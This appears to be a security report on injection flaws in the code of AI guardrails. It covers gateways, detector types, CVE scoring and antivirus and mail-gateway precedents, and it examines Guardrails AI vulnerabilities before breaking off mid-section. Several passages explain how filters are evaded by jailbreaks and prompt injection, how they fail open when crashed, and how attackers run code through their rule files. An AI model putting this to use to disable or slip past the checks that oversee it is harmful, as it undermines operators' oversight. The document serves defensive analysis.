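# Injection flaws in the code of AI safety filters

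## What guardrails are and how an injection flaw arises

A guardrail, or safety filter, is a component outside a language model that checks, blocks or changes the model's inputs, outputs or actions. Companies put guardrails around chatbots and AI agents (models that act through other software) to refuse requests for dangerous material, strip out personal data and catch text that tries to take over the model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), counts only mechanisms that leave the model's weights unchanged as guardrails.

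Guardrails are also ordinary programs. They process text from strangers, they often run close to passwords and keys, and every request passes through them. A programming mistake in one can let an attacker run code on the server, read its files, reach the machines behind it or shut the guardrail down. An injection flaw is a mistake of this kind that lets someone else's data act as instructions.

### One request, step by step

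Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant whether a supplier's latest invoice matches the order. The application adds a system message (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and a list of tools the model may use, such as a search of the orders database. It sends these with the question to an LLM gateway, a server that passes an organisation's requests to model providers, holds the keys for those providers and often runs the guardrails too. The documentation for LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, describes this arrangement in detail.

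The input check comes first, and the guardrail receives much more than the employee's question. Under LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, the gateway sends an outside guardrail the request's text and images, the tool definitions and, for chat requests, the full conversation with system and user messages labelled. It also sends the caller's user, team and organisation identifiers, an email address, and a hash (a one-way fingerprint) of the caller's gateway key, but not the key itself. The gateway forwards the values of only a few request headers and marks the rest as present.

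A guardrail's access depends on where it runs. An outside service runs on its own machine and sees what the gateway sends it, while code that runs inside the gateway shares the gateway's environment. The start-up command in LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* passes the OpenAI key into a container (a package that isolates a program and its files) and mounts the guardrail's code there. The guardrail reads its own key from the container's environment, and nothing in ordinary Python prevents it from also reading the OpenAI key or opening a network connection. A guardrail can also run as its own server. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes one with two addresses, one that only checks messages and one that runs the input check, model and output check in sequence. The second address needs access to a model, and that access is also worth stealing.

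The request now goes to the model, which outputs a command to search the orders database. A model only writes text, so another program has to recognise the command and carry it out. NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* assign this to a dispatch engine, which extracts the parameters and passes them to an internal interface. Only that interface should hold the database credentials. NVIDIA advises treating the model as a web browser under the user's complete control and trusting nothing it produces. The guidelines also recommend logging the text that triggered each call, the parameters, the user's authorisation details and the result. The log is useful after an attack, but it also exposes conversations and business data to anyone who breaks into a component that can read it.

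The supplier's invoice comes back as a tool response and contains text that no employee wrote. Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, offers four checkpoints: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool checkpoints are still in preview and work only for agents. An operator can easily leave them out, because an agent's guardrail fully overrides the underlying model's guardrail. If the agent's guardrail has no controls for tool calls and responses, they pass unscanned.

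The output check comes last and may read the whole exchange. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a commercial filter from the AI security company Gray Swan. The gateway sends this filter the conversation, the answer and the tool definitions, so that it can judge whether the answer follows from what came before. A customer who switches on only the output check therefore still sends users' prompts and tool results to the vendor. When an answer streams to the user piece by piece, LiteLLM's standard after-the-call hook for custom guardrails inspects the text only after the user has received it, so the hook can record a violation but not block it. Blocking requires a separate hook that works on the pieces as they arrive.

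### Four forms of guardrail

A guardrail contains one or more detectors, each of which is a single check. The simplest detectors are patterns and schemas. A pattern, usually a regular expression, describes a class of strings, such as nine digits grouped like an American social security number. A schema lists the fields and types that structured data must have. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library currently includes detectors of this form. NVIDIA's *Agentic Security* describes the library's check for code, SQL and template injection, which starts from YARA rules. These rules are sets of strings or binary patterns joined by a logical condition. Many pattern checks act as deny-lists, which refuse listed items and let everything else through.

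Classifiers are trained models that sort text into categories. Microsoft's Foundry guardrails use them to flag hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence and attempted attacks on the model. For all of these except attacks, the operator sets how severe the content must be before a control reacts.

A full language model, acting as a judge, can do the same work. Gray Swan's Cygnal returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a text is to violate a policy. The operator sets the threshold and can also describe categories in plain words or turn on a reasoning mode. The term "guard model" covers both classifiers and language models used as detectors.

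The fourth form is custom code. LiteLLM's *Custom Code Guardrail* lets an administrator add a function, written in a Python-like language, to the gateway's configuration. The gateway runs the function on requests or responses, and it returns a decision to allow, block, flag or modify them. The function can match patterns, validate schemas and call other web services. Cloudera's *Custom Guardrail* allows arbitrary Python for cases that the company's content filters and LLM judge cannot cover, such as business rules or checks that depend on earlier requests. Since this form executes whatever an administrator writes, the gateway must contain it. LiteLLM uses a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to stop code from reaching the rest of the machine. The sandbox forbids imports, file access and functions that run text as code, and by default ends any run after 30 seconds.

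Products often combine these forms. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in production at Meta that combines a jailbreak classifier, a model that audits an agent's reasoning and an analyser for the code an agent writes. Any developer who can write a regular expression or a prompt can add a scanner to the system.

Wang and colleagues classify guardrails along six dimensions, including the stage at which a guardrail acts, its technique (rules, statistical models or language models) and how explainable its decisions are. The techniques do not include a separate category for code that administrators write. None of the six dimensions covers which keys, files or network addresses the guardrail can access, although this access determines how much damage an injection flaw can do.

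### Data taken for an instruction

Injection flaws are decades older than language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces them to a recurring confusion of data with instructions. In SQL injection, the classic case, a visitor types something into a web form and the database executes part of it as a command. Programmers can prevent this completely with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance so that the database can never read the visitor's text as part of it.

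Code injection is the same confusion with program code. MITRE's *CWE-94*, an entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as building code from outside input without neutralising the parts that could change what the code does. In MITRE's example, a small program adds up numbers from a user by passing the typed line to a Python function that evaluates text as code. If the user types "2+3" in place of a number, the program works out 5. That input is harmless, but the user could run harmful code on someone else's machine in the same way. The fix is to convert each item to a whole number and reject anything that does not convert. MITRE also advises against relying only on a search for bad inputs, since it is likely to miss some.

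Template injection works through a template engine, the software that fills the gaps in prepared text such as "Dear [name]". These engines have their own small command languages. MITRE's *CWE-1336* gives the example of entering seven times seven as a template expression. If the output shows 49, as in "Dear 49", the engine has calculated the expression when it should have copied it as text. MITRE classifies this weakness as a kind of code injection because many template languages are powerful enough to have the same effect.

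In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker supplies an address and the server sends a request to it. For example, a link-preview service inside an office network might fetch the office printer's status page for an outsider who can't open it directly. The more valuable targets are internal databases and the metadata addresses from which cloud machines obtain credentials. Guardrails designed to call other services are exposed to this attack. LiteLLM checks every address that custom guardrail code tries to contact, including each redirect, and blocks private and metadata addresses unless the operator has listed the host as allowed. One setting turns off this check for the whole gateway.

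Regular-expression denial of service (ReDoS) ties up a processor with a pattern or an input that takes extremely long to match. Some patterns can divide a row of identical letters in many ways, and the matching software tries every division before it reports no match, so a slightly longer row can double the work. ReDoS clearly fits the definition of an injection flaw when the attacker can supply the pattern, because the pattern is an instruction to the matching software. The definition fits only loosely when the attacker controls just the text.

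Prompt injection is text that a language model follows as an instruction although it arrived as data. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it. David C argues against comparing this to SQL injection, because a database handles commands and data separately, while a language model only predicts the next token from a single sequence of text. There may therefore never be an equivalent of the parameterised query. A deny-list of suspicious phrases offers little protection, since an attacker can keep rephrasing. On this view, designers should assume that the model can be confused and limit what it can do when it is. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection topped the August 2026 risk list of the security foundation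 OWASP for the third year running, although recorded incidents remain relatively few.

Prompt injection and code injection can occur in a chain. Among its real cases of code injection, MITRE lists a mathematics component in an LLM framework that translated a user's text into a Python expression and executed it, and calls this a variant of prompt injection. Prompt injection has no complete cure, but the code injection does, because the component need not have executed the expression. An advisory that classifies the whole chain as prompt injection can make a repairable bug look impossible to fix.

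### Evasion and exploitation

A guardrail can fail an operator by giving the wrong verdict. This is evasion, and most research on guardrails studies it. Wang and colleagues state it formally. Let *P* be the prompt, *R* the model's response and *G* the harmful goal. A jailbreak succeeds against an input filter when two conditions hold together:

Assess(guardrail, *P*) = allow, and Judge(*R*, *G*) = true.

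The formula's two conditions are that the filter lets the prompt *P* through and that the response *R* serves the harmful goal. For an output filter, *R* replaces *P* in the first condition. Three measures follow from the formula: the share of attacks that pass the filter, the share that also draw harmful output from the model, and the share of innocent requests that the filter blocks.

Exploitation is a different failure, in which the attacker uses the filter to get into the system or disables it. A guardrail could run an attacker's code while parsing a message and still correctly block that message. A filter with a perfect score on all three measures could therefore have such a flaw, because none of them tests for it. Injection flaws in guardrail code are a form of exploitation. Prompt injection against a guard model can be either evasion or exploitation. It is evasion if the text only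 causes the model to answer "safe", and exploitation if the model's output then steers a program that executes it.

When a guardrail stops working, it can either fail closed, blocking all traffic, or fail open, letting traffic through unchecked. An attacker who can crash or stall a filter that fails open gets the same result as one who fools it. If the filter fails closed, the attacker can take the whole application offline. NVIDIA recommends failing closed wherever possible, but products differ in their defaults. LiteLLM's general interface for outside guardrails and its *Vigil Guard* integration both fail closed. The company describes the general interface's setting for ignoring all errors as a complete bypass on failure. The Cygnal integration fails open. If the service times out (after 30 seconds by default) or returns an unusable score, the gateway logs the failure and lets the request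 proceed.

Custom guardrail code can include steps that no setting controls. One of LiteLLM's published sample functions calls an outside moderation service and returns "allow" if the call fails. A comment in the sample leaves that choice to the administrator, but a guardrail that uses the sample unchanged will fail open.

### How to read a vulnerability record

Most public knowledge of these flaws comes from CVE records. A CVE number identifies one disclosed flaw in one product. The record lists the organisation that issued it, the affected versions and usually the type of flaw, given as a number from the CWE catalogue that MITRE maintains. CWE-94 is code injection, CWE-1336 is template injection, and CWE-1427 covers prompts built in such a way that a model cannot tell user input from the developer's directives. Most records also include a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10, with a string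 of abbreviations that shows how the scorer arrived at it.

*Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), lists records of the third type. The three below show how the fields work, though none of them concerns a guardrail.

| Field | GitLab, CVE-2024-3303 | Salesforce Anypoint Code Builder, CVE-2025-10875 | Windsurf, CVE-2025-36730 |
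|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer of the record | GitLab | Salesforce | Tenable, a security company |
| Attack route | Network | Network | Local |
| Complexity | High | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | Low | None | None |
| Action by a victim | Required | None | Active |
| Harm to confidentiality / integrity / availability | High / high / none | Low / low / none | Low / low / low |
| Score | 6.4 (CVSS 3.1) | 6.5 (CVSS 3.1) | 4.6 (CVSS 4.0) |

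"Privileges required" means the access an attacker must have before the attack begins. "None" means no account, "low" means the rights of an ordinary user, and "high" means the rights of an administrator. On an LLM gateway, "low" would typically be anyone with a working gateway key, which in a large company can be every employee. A flaw that can be exploited only by people allowed to edit guardrail code would normally count as "high", unless the gateway fails to check who is editing.

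A flaw's total score can mislead about how much harm it could do. GitLab's flaw could expose the contents of private issues, and its record lists the harm to confidentiality as high. It scores slightly below the Salesforce flaw, whose listed harms are low, because the GitLab attack is harder, needs an account and depends on a victim's action. It also matters who assigned the score. Salesforce published its record without one, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it. CISA also notes on each record whether it knows of any exploitation. It entered "none" for the GitLab and Salesforce flaws, and a proof of concept for the flaw in Windsurf, an AI code editor.

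The list of affected versions can also be inconsistent. Another Salesforce record on the CIRCL page, CVE-2025-64318, lists every version before 1.12.1 as affected in one field, but only those before 1.11.6 in the field meant for automatic matching. A scanner that relies on the second field would treat the versions in between as safe.

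## Why a filter can add risk: secure-coding theory and older security products

Every request passes through a guardrail, so anyone who can send a message can reach a mistake in its code. A filter makes an operator safer only if the attacks it stops outweigh the attacks it makes possible. The argument that a filter adds risk rests on five points: it must parse hostile input, its rules often run as code, it may read an input differently from the system behind it, its deny-lists are incomplete, and it tends to hold high privileges. Each point is older than language models, and antivirus software and email gateways already provide evidence on several of them.

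### The argument in five steps

To check a message, a filter has to parse it, which means breaking it into parts and working out what each part is. Some of those messages come from attackers. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles, and *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) still taught them to computer security students. One is economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. This matters particularly for protection software because a mistake that opens an unwanted way in does not show up in normal use, since ordinary users never try it. Someone has to find it by inspecting the code line by line, which is practical only if there is little code.

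The library fastapi-guard shows how parsing input can add risk. It protects web services built with the Python framework FastAPI and is not an AI product, but it works like a pattern-based guardrail, scanning each incoming request with regular expressions for signs of an attack. Some of its patterns were so inefficient that one request of a few kilobytes could make a service unresponsive for hours, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53539* (2025). The catalogue type is CWE-1333, inefficient regular expression complexity. Matching time grew polynomially, which is slower than the doubling described earlier, but if time grows with the cube of the length, an input ten times as long takes a thousand times as long. The attacker needed no account. According to CIRCL's *GHSA-j47q-rc62-w448* (2025), the scanning was on by default, and a single-threaded worker could not serve anyone else while it was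 stuck. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53539* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as 7.5 (high) under version 3 of CVSS and 6.9 (medium) under version 4.0.

The repair in version 3.0.1 caused a second flaw. It capped the length of text that the patterns would match, which stopped the runaway matching but let attack strings longer than the cap go undetected. OSV's *CVE-2025-54365* (2025) reports that an attacker could bypass most of the patterns. This second record appeared 16 days after the first, with a fix in version 3.0.2. Any detector that must answer quickly involves a similar choice between reading a long input to the end and stopping early with some rule for handling the rest.

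Some guardrails accept whole functions as rules, and even a regular expression is a small program for the matching software. Whoever can write a rule can therefore give instructions to the server. If the rule editor does not check who is using it, the result is code injection (CWE-94) or, where the rules are templates, template injection (CWE-1336). A filter can also allow operating-system command injection (CWE-78) when it builds a system command out of the material it is inspecting, such as the name of an attached file. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, a lock that needs two keys, held by different people or programs, stays secure if one is lost or misused. For a guardrail, this could mean that one administrator writes a rule and another has to approve it before it runs.

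A filter can also misjudge an input that it has parsed without error. MITRE's *CWE-436*, interpretation conflict, covers cases where one product acts wrongly because it handles an input differently from another product. MITRE places the problem mainly in proxies, firewalls, antivirus software and other intermediaries. It cites a 1998 paper by Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham, who found that operating systems handled unusual network packets so differently that some attacks could be difficult or impossible for an intrusion detector to recognise. Its other examples include antivirus products that missed attachments because of slightly irregular email headers, which some mail programs accepted. A guardrail runs the same risk if it checks a tool call with one parser and the program that executes the call uses another, because the two parsers may end a parameter at different points.

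Testing each part separately will not reveal a conflict of this kind. Ali and Smith point out in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* that two components can each look free of bugs and still disagree. They add that isolating a parser from a large code base is hard, as is proving that two parsers are equivalent. Momot, Bratus and colleagues trace input-handling bugs to two patterns: disagreements between parsers, and checks too weak to establish the properties of its input that the program later relies on. They are more optimistic than Ali and Smith, arguing that both patterns come from avoidable weaknesses in how people develop software.

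MITRE's *CWE-184* describes protections that rely on an incomplete list of disallowed inputs, a weakness of deny-lists that better engineering can reduce but not remove. Such lists often cover only the best-known bad inputs, and MITRE notes that developers may adopt them as a quick fix instead of repairing the root cause. In one of its examples, a program replaces dangerous characters in a username before putting the name into a system command. The list omits the character that separates commands, and the program inserts that same character when it replaces others, so the clean-up can itself complete an attack. MITRE advises using deny-lists only to flag suspicious activity and relying on lists of permitted input for protection.

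The difficulty is greatest when the input is source code. A programming language offers endless ways to express the same operation, and a program can work out what to do while it runs, so its text need not contain any forbidden word. Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program will ever behave in a given way. A filter can still be safe if it refuses everything it cannot clear, but it will then refuse harmless programs too. Saltzer and Schroeder reached a similar conclusion from engineering experience. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, designers base access on permission rather than exclusion, because people complain when a list of permitted items wrongly refuses them, but nobody may notice when a list of forbidden items wrongly lets someone in. A later section covers LiteLLM's deny-list for custom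 guardrail code.

How serious these problems are depends on the software's privileges. MITRE's *CWE-250* covers software that runs with more privileges than its task requires, a weakness MITRE marks as often prevalent in AI products. Excess privileges can turn a harmless bug into a vulnerability. In one of MITRE's examples, a memory error in a file-transfer program counted as a vulnerability only because the program ran with special privileges, which most programs of its kind lacked. Under the principle of least privilege, every program works with the smallest set of privileges that will do the job. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this because it limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs that someone has to audit.

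Filters gain privileges partly because designers follow another sound principle, complete mediation, which requires checking every access to every object. They therefore put the filter where all the traffic passes, which on an LLM gateway is also where the provider keys are. Complete mediation is still compatible with least privilege, because a filter can check messages without having the right to use those keys.

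### Why a prompt has no parameterised query

Most injection flaws have a fix that removes the cause, as the parameterised query does for SQL injection. David C offers a hardware parallel, the Memory Tagging Extension in ARM processors, which labels memory by its purpose and enforces the separation. These fixes work because a database or a processor already treats instructions and data differently, so the programmer only has to make sure that each piece of input is correctly passed as one or the other.

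A language model has no such sides, because it processes everything as one sequence of text. Researchers are trying to detect injection attempts, train models to prioritize instructions over instruction-like text in the data, and mark which part of a prompt is data. David C regards all three as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. They make attacks harder but don't guarantee protection, and David C warns buyers against any product that is supposed to "stop" prompt injection.

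David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, an established term for a privileged program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". To limit the damage, he recommends that a model's privileges drop to the level of whichever party's text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

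Guard models read strangers' text on every request, so under this rule a guard model should have no more rights than a stranger. It should only return a verdict, and the program that receives the verdict should accept only the expected values. MITRE has a separate weakness type, CWE-1426, for products that fail to validate a generative model's output.

### A worked calculation

The argument so far shows that a filter can do harm, but not when the harm exceeds the benefit. The numbers below are invented and serve only to show how the terms combine. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $100,000. A filter prevents 80% of such attacks, but a flaw in the filter adds a 1% yearly chance of a server compromise that would cost $1 million. The expected yearly benefit is

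net benefit = (share prevented × chance of attack × loss) − (added chance of compromise × cost of compromise).

The filter saves 0.8 × 0.1 × $100,000 = $8,000 a year and costs 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, so the company loses $2,000 a year by using it. If the company moves the filter to a machine with no keys and no access to internal systems, so that a compromise costs only $100,000, the filter's yearly cost falls to $1,000 and the company gains $7,000 a year by using it.

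| Invented example | Saved per year | Added cost per year | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter stops 80%, high privileges | $8,000 | $10,000 | −$2,000 |
| Filter stops 100%, high privileges | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Filter stops 80%, reduced privileges | $8,000 | $1,000 | +$7,000 |

The middle row shows that, with these figures, a perfect detector that kept its privileges would only break even, so improving accuracy alone could not produce a net benefit. The original filter breaks even if a compromise costs $800,000, or if the added chance of one falls from 1% to 0.8%.

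The calculation leaves out the price of the filter and the innocent requests it blocks. It also treats a loss of $1 million as ten times as bad as a loss of $100,000, which understates the harm to a company that the larger loss would bankrupt. The added chance of compromise is the hardest figure to estimate, because an operator can count the messages a filter blocks but will usually learn of a flaw only when somebody reports or exploits it.

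### Antivirus engines

Antivirus software is the oldest large test of the argument that a filter can add risk. In June 2016, Tavis Ormandy of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero published critical flaws in the scanning engine that Symantec used across its Symantec and Norton products (Ormandy, 2016). Hackett (2016) reported in *Google Found Disastrous Symantec and Norton Vulnerabilities* that the flaws affected 17 enterprise products and eight products for consumers and small businesses. Attackers could exploit the flaws in the default configuration, without any action by the victim. Symantec's software intercepted all input and output on the machine, so it scanned an emailed file on arrival, even if nobody opened it. An attack could therefore have spread from machine to machine unaided.

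One of the flaws was in an unpacker, a tool that the scanner needed. Developers often compress their programs with "packers", which change how the files look, so antivirus companies write unpackers to recover the originals. Symantec's unpacker for one such format reserved memory according to one size stated in the file and copied in data according to another, and an attacker controlled both. If the second size was larger, the data overflowed into neighbouring memory, which can let an attacker take over the program. On Windows the unpacker ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and on Linux and Mac it ran as root, the account with full control. David C counts exploiting buffer overflows like this one among the cases where data ends up as instructions, so the flaw belongs to the same family as SQL injection.

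Ormandy also found that the engine used code derived from open-source libraries that Symantec had not updated for at least seven years. Dozens of publicly known vulnerabilities in those libraries affected Symantec's products, and some had public exploits. Ormandy had earlier reported similar weaknesses in products from Comodo, ESET, Kaspersky and FireEye, and wrote that vendors often cut corners on sandboxing and secure development.

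This is good evidence for two of the five steps, parsing hostile input and running with excess privilege. It does not show how often attackers used such flaws. Ormandy built a reliable exploit for one of them but did not report attacks on Symantec's customers, and Symantec fixed the bugs quickly.

### The Barracuda email gateway

In the Barracuda case, attackers found the flaw first. The company's Email Security Gateway is an appliance that filters an organisation's mail. On 19 May 2023, Barracuda identified a vulnerability in the module that first screens incoming attachments, and it patched all appliances the next day (Barracuda, 2023). The flaw, CVE-2023-2868, was a command injection with a severity score of 9.8. When the gateway examined an attached archive, it put the names of the files inside into a system command without cleaning them, so an attacker could write a file name that ran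 as a command with the gateway's own privileges. This is one of the two patterns that Momot and colleagues describe, because the program used each file name without checking that it was only a name.

Barracuda had brought in the security company Mandiant to investigate. Mandiant's report, *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023), attributes the attacks with high confidence to an espionage group working in support of China. The group had been sending malicious attachments since at least 10 October 2022, more than seven months before Barracuda noticed. The attackers stole data, in some cases moved from the gateway into the victim's network, and hid back doors in the gateway's mail-handling modules. Almost a third of the affected organisations were government agencies. Barracuda estimated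 that about 5% of active appliances showed signs of compromise, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Linked to Novel Chinese APT*.

The emails looked like clumsy spam, and some still had unfilled placeholders. Larsen and colleagues think the group probably did this on purpose, so that spam filters would flag the messages or analysts would not bother to investigate them. Correctly flagging an email did not stop the attack, because the attacker's command ran while the gateway was screening the attachment.

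The attacks continued after the patch. The group altered its malware within days and, between 22 and 24 May, targeted victims in at least 16 countries. Barracuda then told affected customers to replace their appliances. CISA's *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) also advised customers who had managed the appliance with powerful accounts, such as network administrator accounts, to investigate every credential used on it. An attacker who compromises a filter can therefore also gain the privileges of the people who log in to maintain it.

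The case supports the steps about hostile input, data run as commands, and privilege. It provides no evidence about conflicts between parsers or about deny-lists, since the code had no list to get around. For those, the evidence from older products is mostly MITRE's collection of antivirus bypasses and incomplete filters, which let attackers evade the filter but did not give them control of it.

### Attacks stopped, and the limits of the comparison

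Records of flaws in security products leave out the attacks those products stopped. Ormandy and the Mandiant team did not count those attacks, so their findings cannot show that an organisation would have been safer without antivirus software or a mail gateway. Ormandy did not recommend going without antivirus, but called it a "significant tradeoff" that administrators should keep in mind. About 95% of Barracuda's active appliances showed no sign of compromise and presumably went on blocking malicious mail. Dangerous parsing would also continue without the filter, because a mail program or word processor would open the same attachment. Malicious email is so common that the chance of a costly attack without any filter must be far above the 10% in the invented example. If it were 100%, the same filter would save $80,000 a year against an added cost of $10,000.

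This is a strong argument against abandoning filters, but it does not justify their privileges. Symantec's unpacker did not need to run in the kernel to recognise a virus, and Ormandy recommended sandboxing such code. The damage from a compromised filter depends mostly on its access, which an engineer can often reduce without losing the detection that makes the filter useful.

How far the record of older security products applies to guardrails depends partly on what each product prevents. An antivirus engine tries to stop hostile code from taking over a machine, and a flaw in the engine leads to the same kind of harm. A guardrail on a simple chatbot mostly prevents offensive or dangerous text, but a flaw in it may expose a server and its keys. The risk a guardrail adds can therefore be larger, relative to the harm it prevents, than the risk antivirus software adds. A guardrail is easier to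 justify on an agent that can send payments or delete files, because the attacks it stops could also do serious damage.

The bugs also differ. Symantec's were memory errors in code that handled complicated binary files. Guardrails mainly handle text and structured messages, and many are written in Python, which manages memory automatically, so Barracuda's command injection is the closer precedent. Neither case is a precedent for guard models, because nobody can patch a language model so that it never mistakes data for an instruction. Symantec could fix its bugs by correcting a size check, and Barracuda could fix its own by cleaning a file name.

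Guardrails are easier to isolate than antivirus programs. An antivirus program has to intercept files on the machine it protects, so some privileged access is hard to avoid. A guardrail needs only a copy of the text and a way to return its result, so an operator can run it on a separate machine that holds no provider keys.

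## Flaws in guardrail libraries and detector services

Researchers and vendors have disclosed injection flaws in two open-source guardrail projects. Guardrails AI is a Python library that checks what a model produces, and guardrails-detectors is a set of checks that Red Hat ships with OpenShift AI, its platform for running models. In every case below, the attacker had to supply the harmful data as a rule or setting, through a rule file, a software package, a schema or a pattern. A chatbot user could not have reached these flaws by typing a message unless the application copied the user's text into the guardrail's settings.

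### A rule file that ran as Python

Developers can write rules for Guardrails AI in RAIL, the company's own XML format for checking the form of a model's output. A RAIL file names the validators (the library's term for detectors) that an output must pass and gives their arguments, such as a maximum length.

HiddenLayer's *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024) explains that Guardrails AI's library treated any argument in curly braces as a Python expression and passed it to eval, the function that runs text as code. The library reported an error if the expression was invalid, but it didn't limit what a valid expression could do. The number-adding program in MITRE's entry on code injection contains the same mistake.

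To exploit the flaw, CVE-2024-45858, an attacker needed a developer to load a malicious file, perhaps one recommended on a forum or stored in a public code repository. The attacker's code ran on the developer's machine as soon as the file loaded, before there was any model output to check. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, rated the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10.

The fix took 71 days from first contact. HiddenLayer wrote to several of the project's administrators on 8 July 2024 and to another the next day. On 16 July, Guardrails AI asked for the report by email. HiddenLayer's timeline has no entry for the next 52 days, so it is unclear whether the report failed to arrive or nobody acted on it. On 6 September, as its planned disclosure date approached, HiddenLayer tried one last time to reach Guardrails AI, which answered the same day. Guardrails AI released the fix in version 0.5.10 on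 17 September, and HiddenLayer published its advisory a day later.

Another flaw in RAIL files became public during the gap. RAIL files use XML, which lets a document pull in the contents of another file through an external entity. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1431* (2026), anyone who loaded RAIL files from outside sources could leak internal files this way. GitLab's *CVE-2024-6961* (2024) dates the disclosure to 21 July 2024. Both flaws came from trusting rule files regardless of who wrote them, but version 0.5.0 fixed only this one.

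Sources differ on which versions contain the eval flaw. HiddenLayer lists 0.2.9 to 0.5.0. GitLab's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024) lists every version from 0.2.9 up to but not including 0.5.10, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1432* (2026) names each release in that range. HiddenLayer's range leaves out versions 0.5.1 to 0.5.9, although Guardrails AI announced the fix only for 0.5.10. Version 0.5.0 may have been the newest that HiddenLayer examined. The developers may also have moved the code, since Safety's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024) places the eval call in a different file and function.

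Positive Technologies' *PT-2024-31815* lists version 0.5.10 itself as affected, with no known fix. This error probably came from the standard description of the flaw, which uses the ambiguous phrase "up to 0.5.10". Operators should treat 0.5.10 as the first repaired version.

### An install command that ran a script from the package

Guardrails AI also runs the Guardrails Hub, a catalogue from which developers install ready-made validators with a single command. Each package includes a manifest, a file that describes its contents and can name a script to run after installation. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) reports that the installer built the script's path from the manifest and ran the script without validating either. An attacker who could publish a package on the Hub could therefore run code on any machine where someone installed it.

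This flaw is real, but it gives an attacker less than the description suggests. A validator is a program, so a developer who installs and uses a malicious one will run the attacker's code anyway. The flaw lets that code run earlier, during installation. This matters most for machines that install packages without using them, such as an automated build server that holds a company's publishing keys.

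The record appeared on 12 May 2026, about two months after MITRE reserved its number. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) shows that the record received a score of 9.8 two days later. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) often adds its own analysis to such records but deferred this one. NVD's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) contains no score from its own analysts and no sign that anyone disputes the flaw.

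It is unclear whether Guardrails AI has fixed the install flaw. GitLab's entry offered no solution as of June 2026, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026), last changed on 1 July, gives 0.6.7 as the last affected version without naming a fixed one. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-40120* (2026) lists versions before 0.6.8 as affected, which would make 0.6.8 the repaired version. But the library had moved well past 0.6.8 by the time the record came out. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-45758* describes a poisoned version 0.10.1 that appeared the day before (covered in a later section). The person who found the install flaw may not have tested any version newer than 0.6.7.

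If so, automated scanners that follow OSV's range will give false reassurance, because they will treat 0.6.8 and every later version as safe. Operators can check whether their own version still runs the script by reading the installer's code.

### Why one flaw scores 7.8 and the other 9.8

Both flaws let an attacker run any code on the victim's machine, and both require the victim to load something. Their scores differ by two points because the scorers filled in two fields differently.

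Version 3.1 of CVSS adds a number for impact to a number for exploitability and rounds the sum up to one decimal place. Both flaws have the highest rating for harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which gives an impact of 5.87. Both also have low complexity and require no privileges. The remaining difference is therefore

exploitability = 5.38 × (weight for attack route) × (weight for victim's action).

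A network attack has a weight of 0.85 and a local one 0.55. A second weight is 0.85 if the victim doesn't have to do anything and 0.62 if they do.

| Flaw and scoring | Attack route | Victim's action | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule file, as HiddenLayer scored it | Local | Required | 1.83 | 7.8 |
| Rule file, as GitHub scored it | Network | Required | 2.84 | 8.8 |
| Validator install, published score | Network | None | 3.89 | 9.8 |
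| Validator install, counting the victim's action | Network | Required | 2.84 | 8.8 |

GitHub classifies the rule-file flaw as a network attack because the file can come from the internet, and OSV's *GHSA-w392-75q8-vr67* (2024) reproduces that score. HiddenLayer's "local" rating is closer to the CVSS definitions, under which tricking someone into opening a malicious document is a local attack. "Network" is easier to defend for the install flaw, since the vulnerable command itself fetches the manifest from the Hub.

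The install flaw's "none" for the victim's action is hard to defend. Halo Security points out that a user or an automated system has to install the package, and that the installer is a developer's tool rather than a service reachable from the internet. Correcting that field gives the install flaw a score of 8.8, the same score GitHub gave the rule-file flaw. The XML leak in RAIL files is also marked "none" in this field, although someone has to load the file. An operator who fixed the flaw scored 9.8 before the one scored 7.8 would be relying on a difference that comes largely from the scorers' judgments.

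### A schema that made a detector send requests

Red Hat's detectors run as a separate service. TrustyAI's *guardrails-detectors* describes them as a collection for use with the FMS Guardrails Orchestrator, a program that sends text to detectors and acts on their results. One detector checks the file type of a text, such as whether it is XML that conforms to a particular schema.

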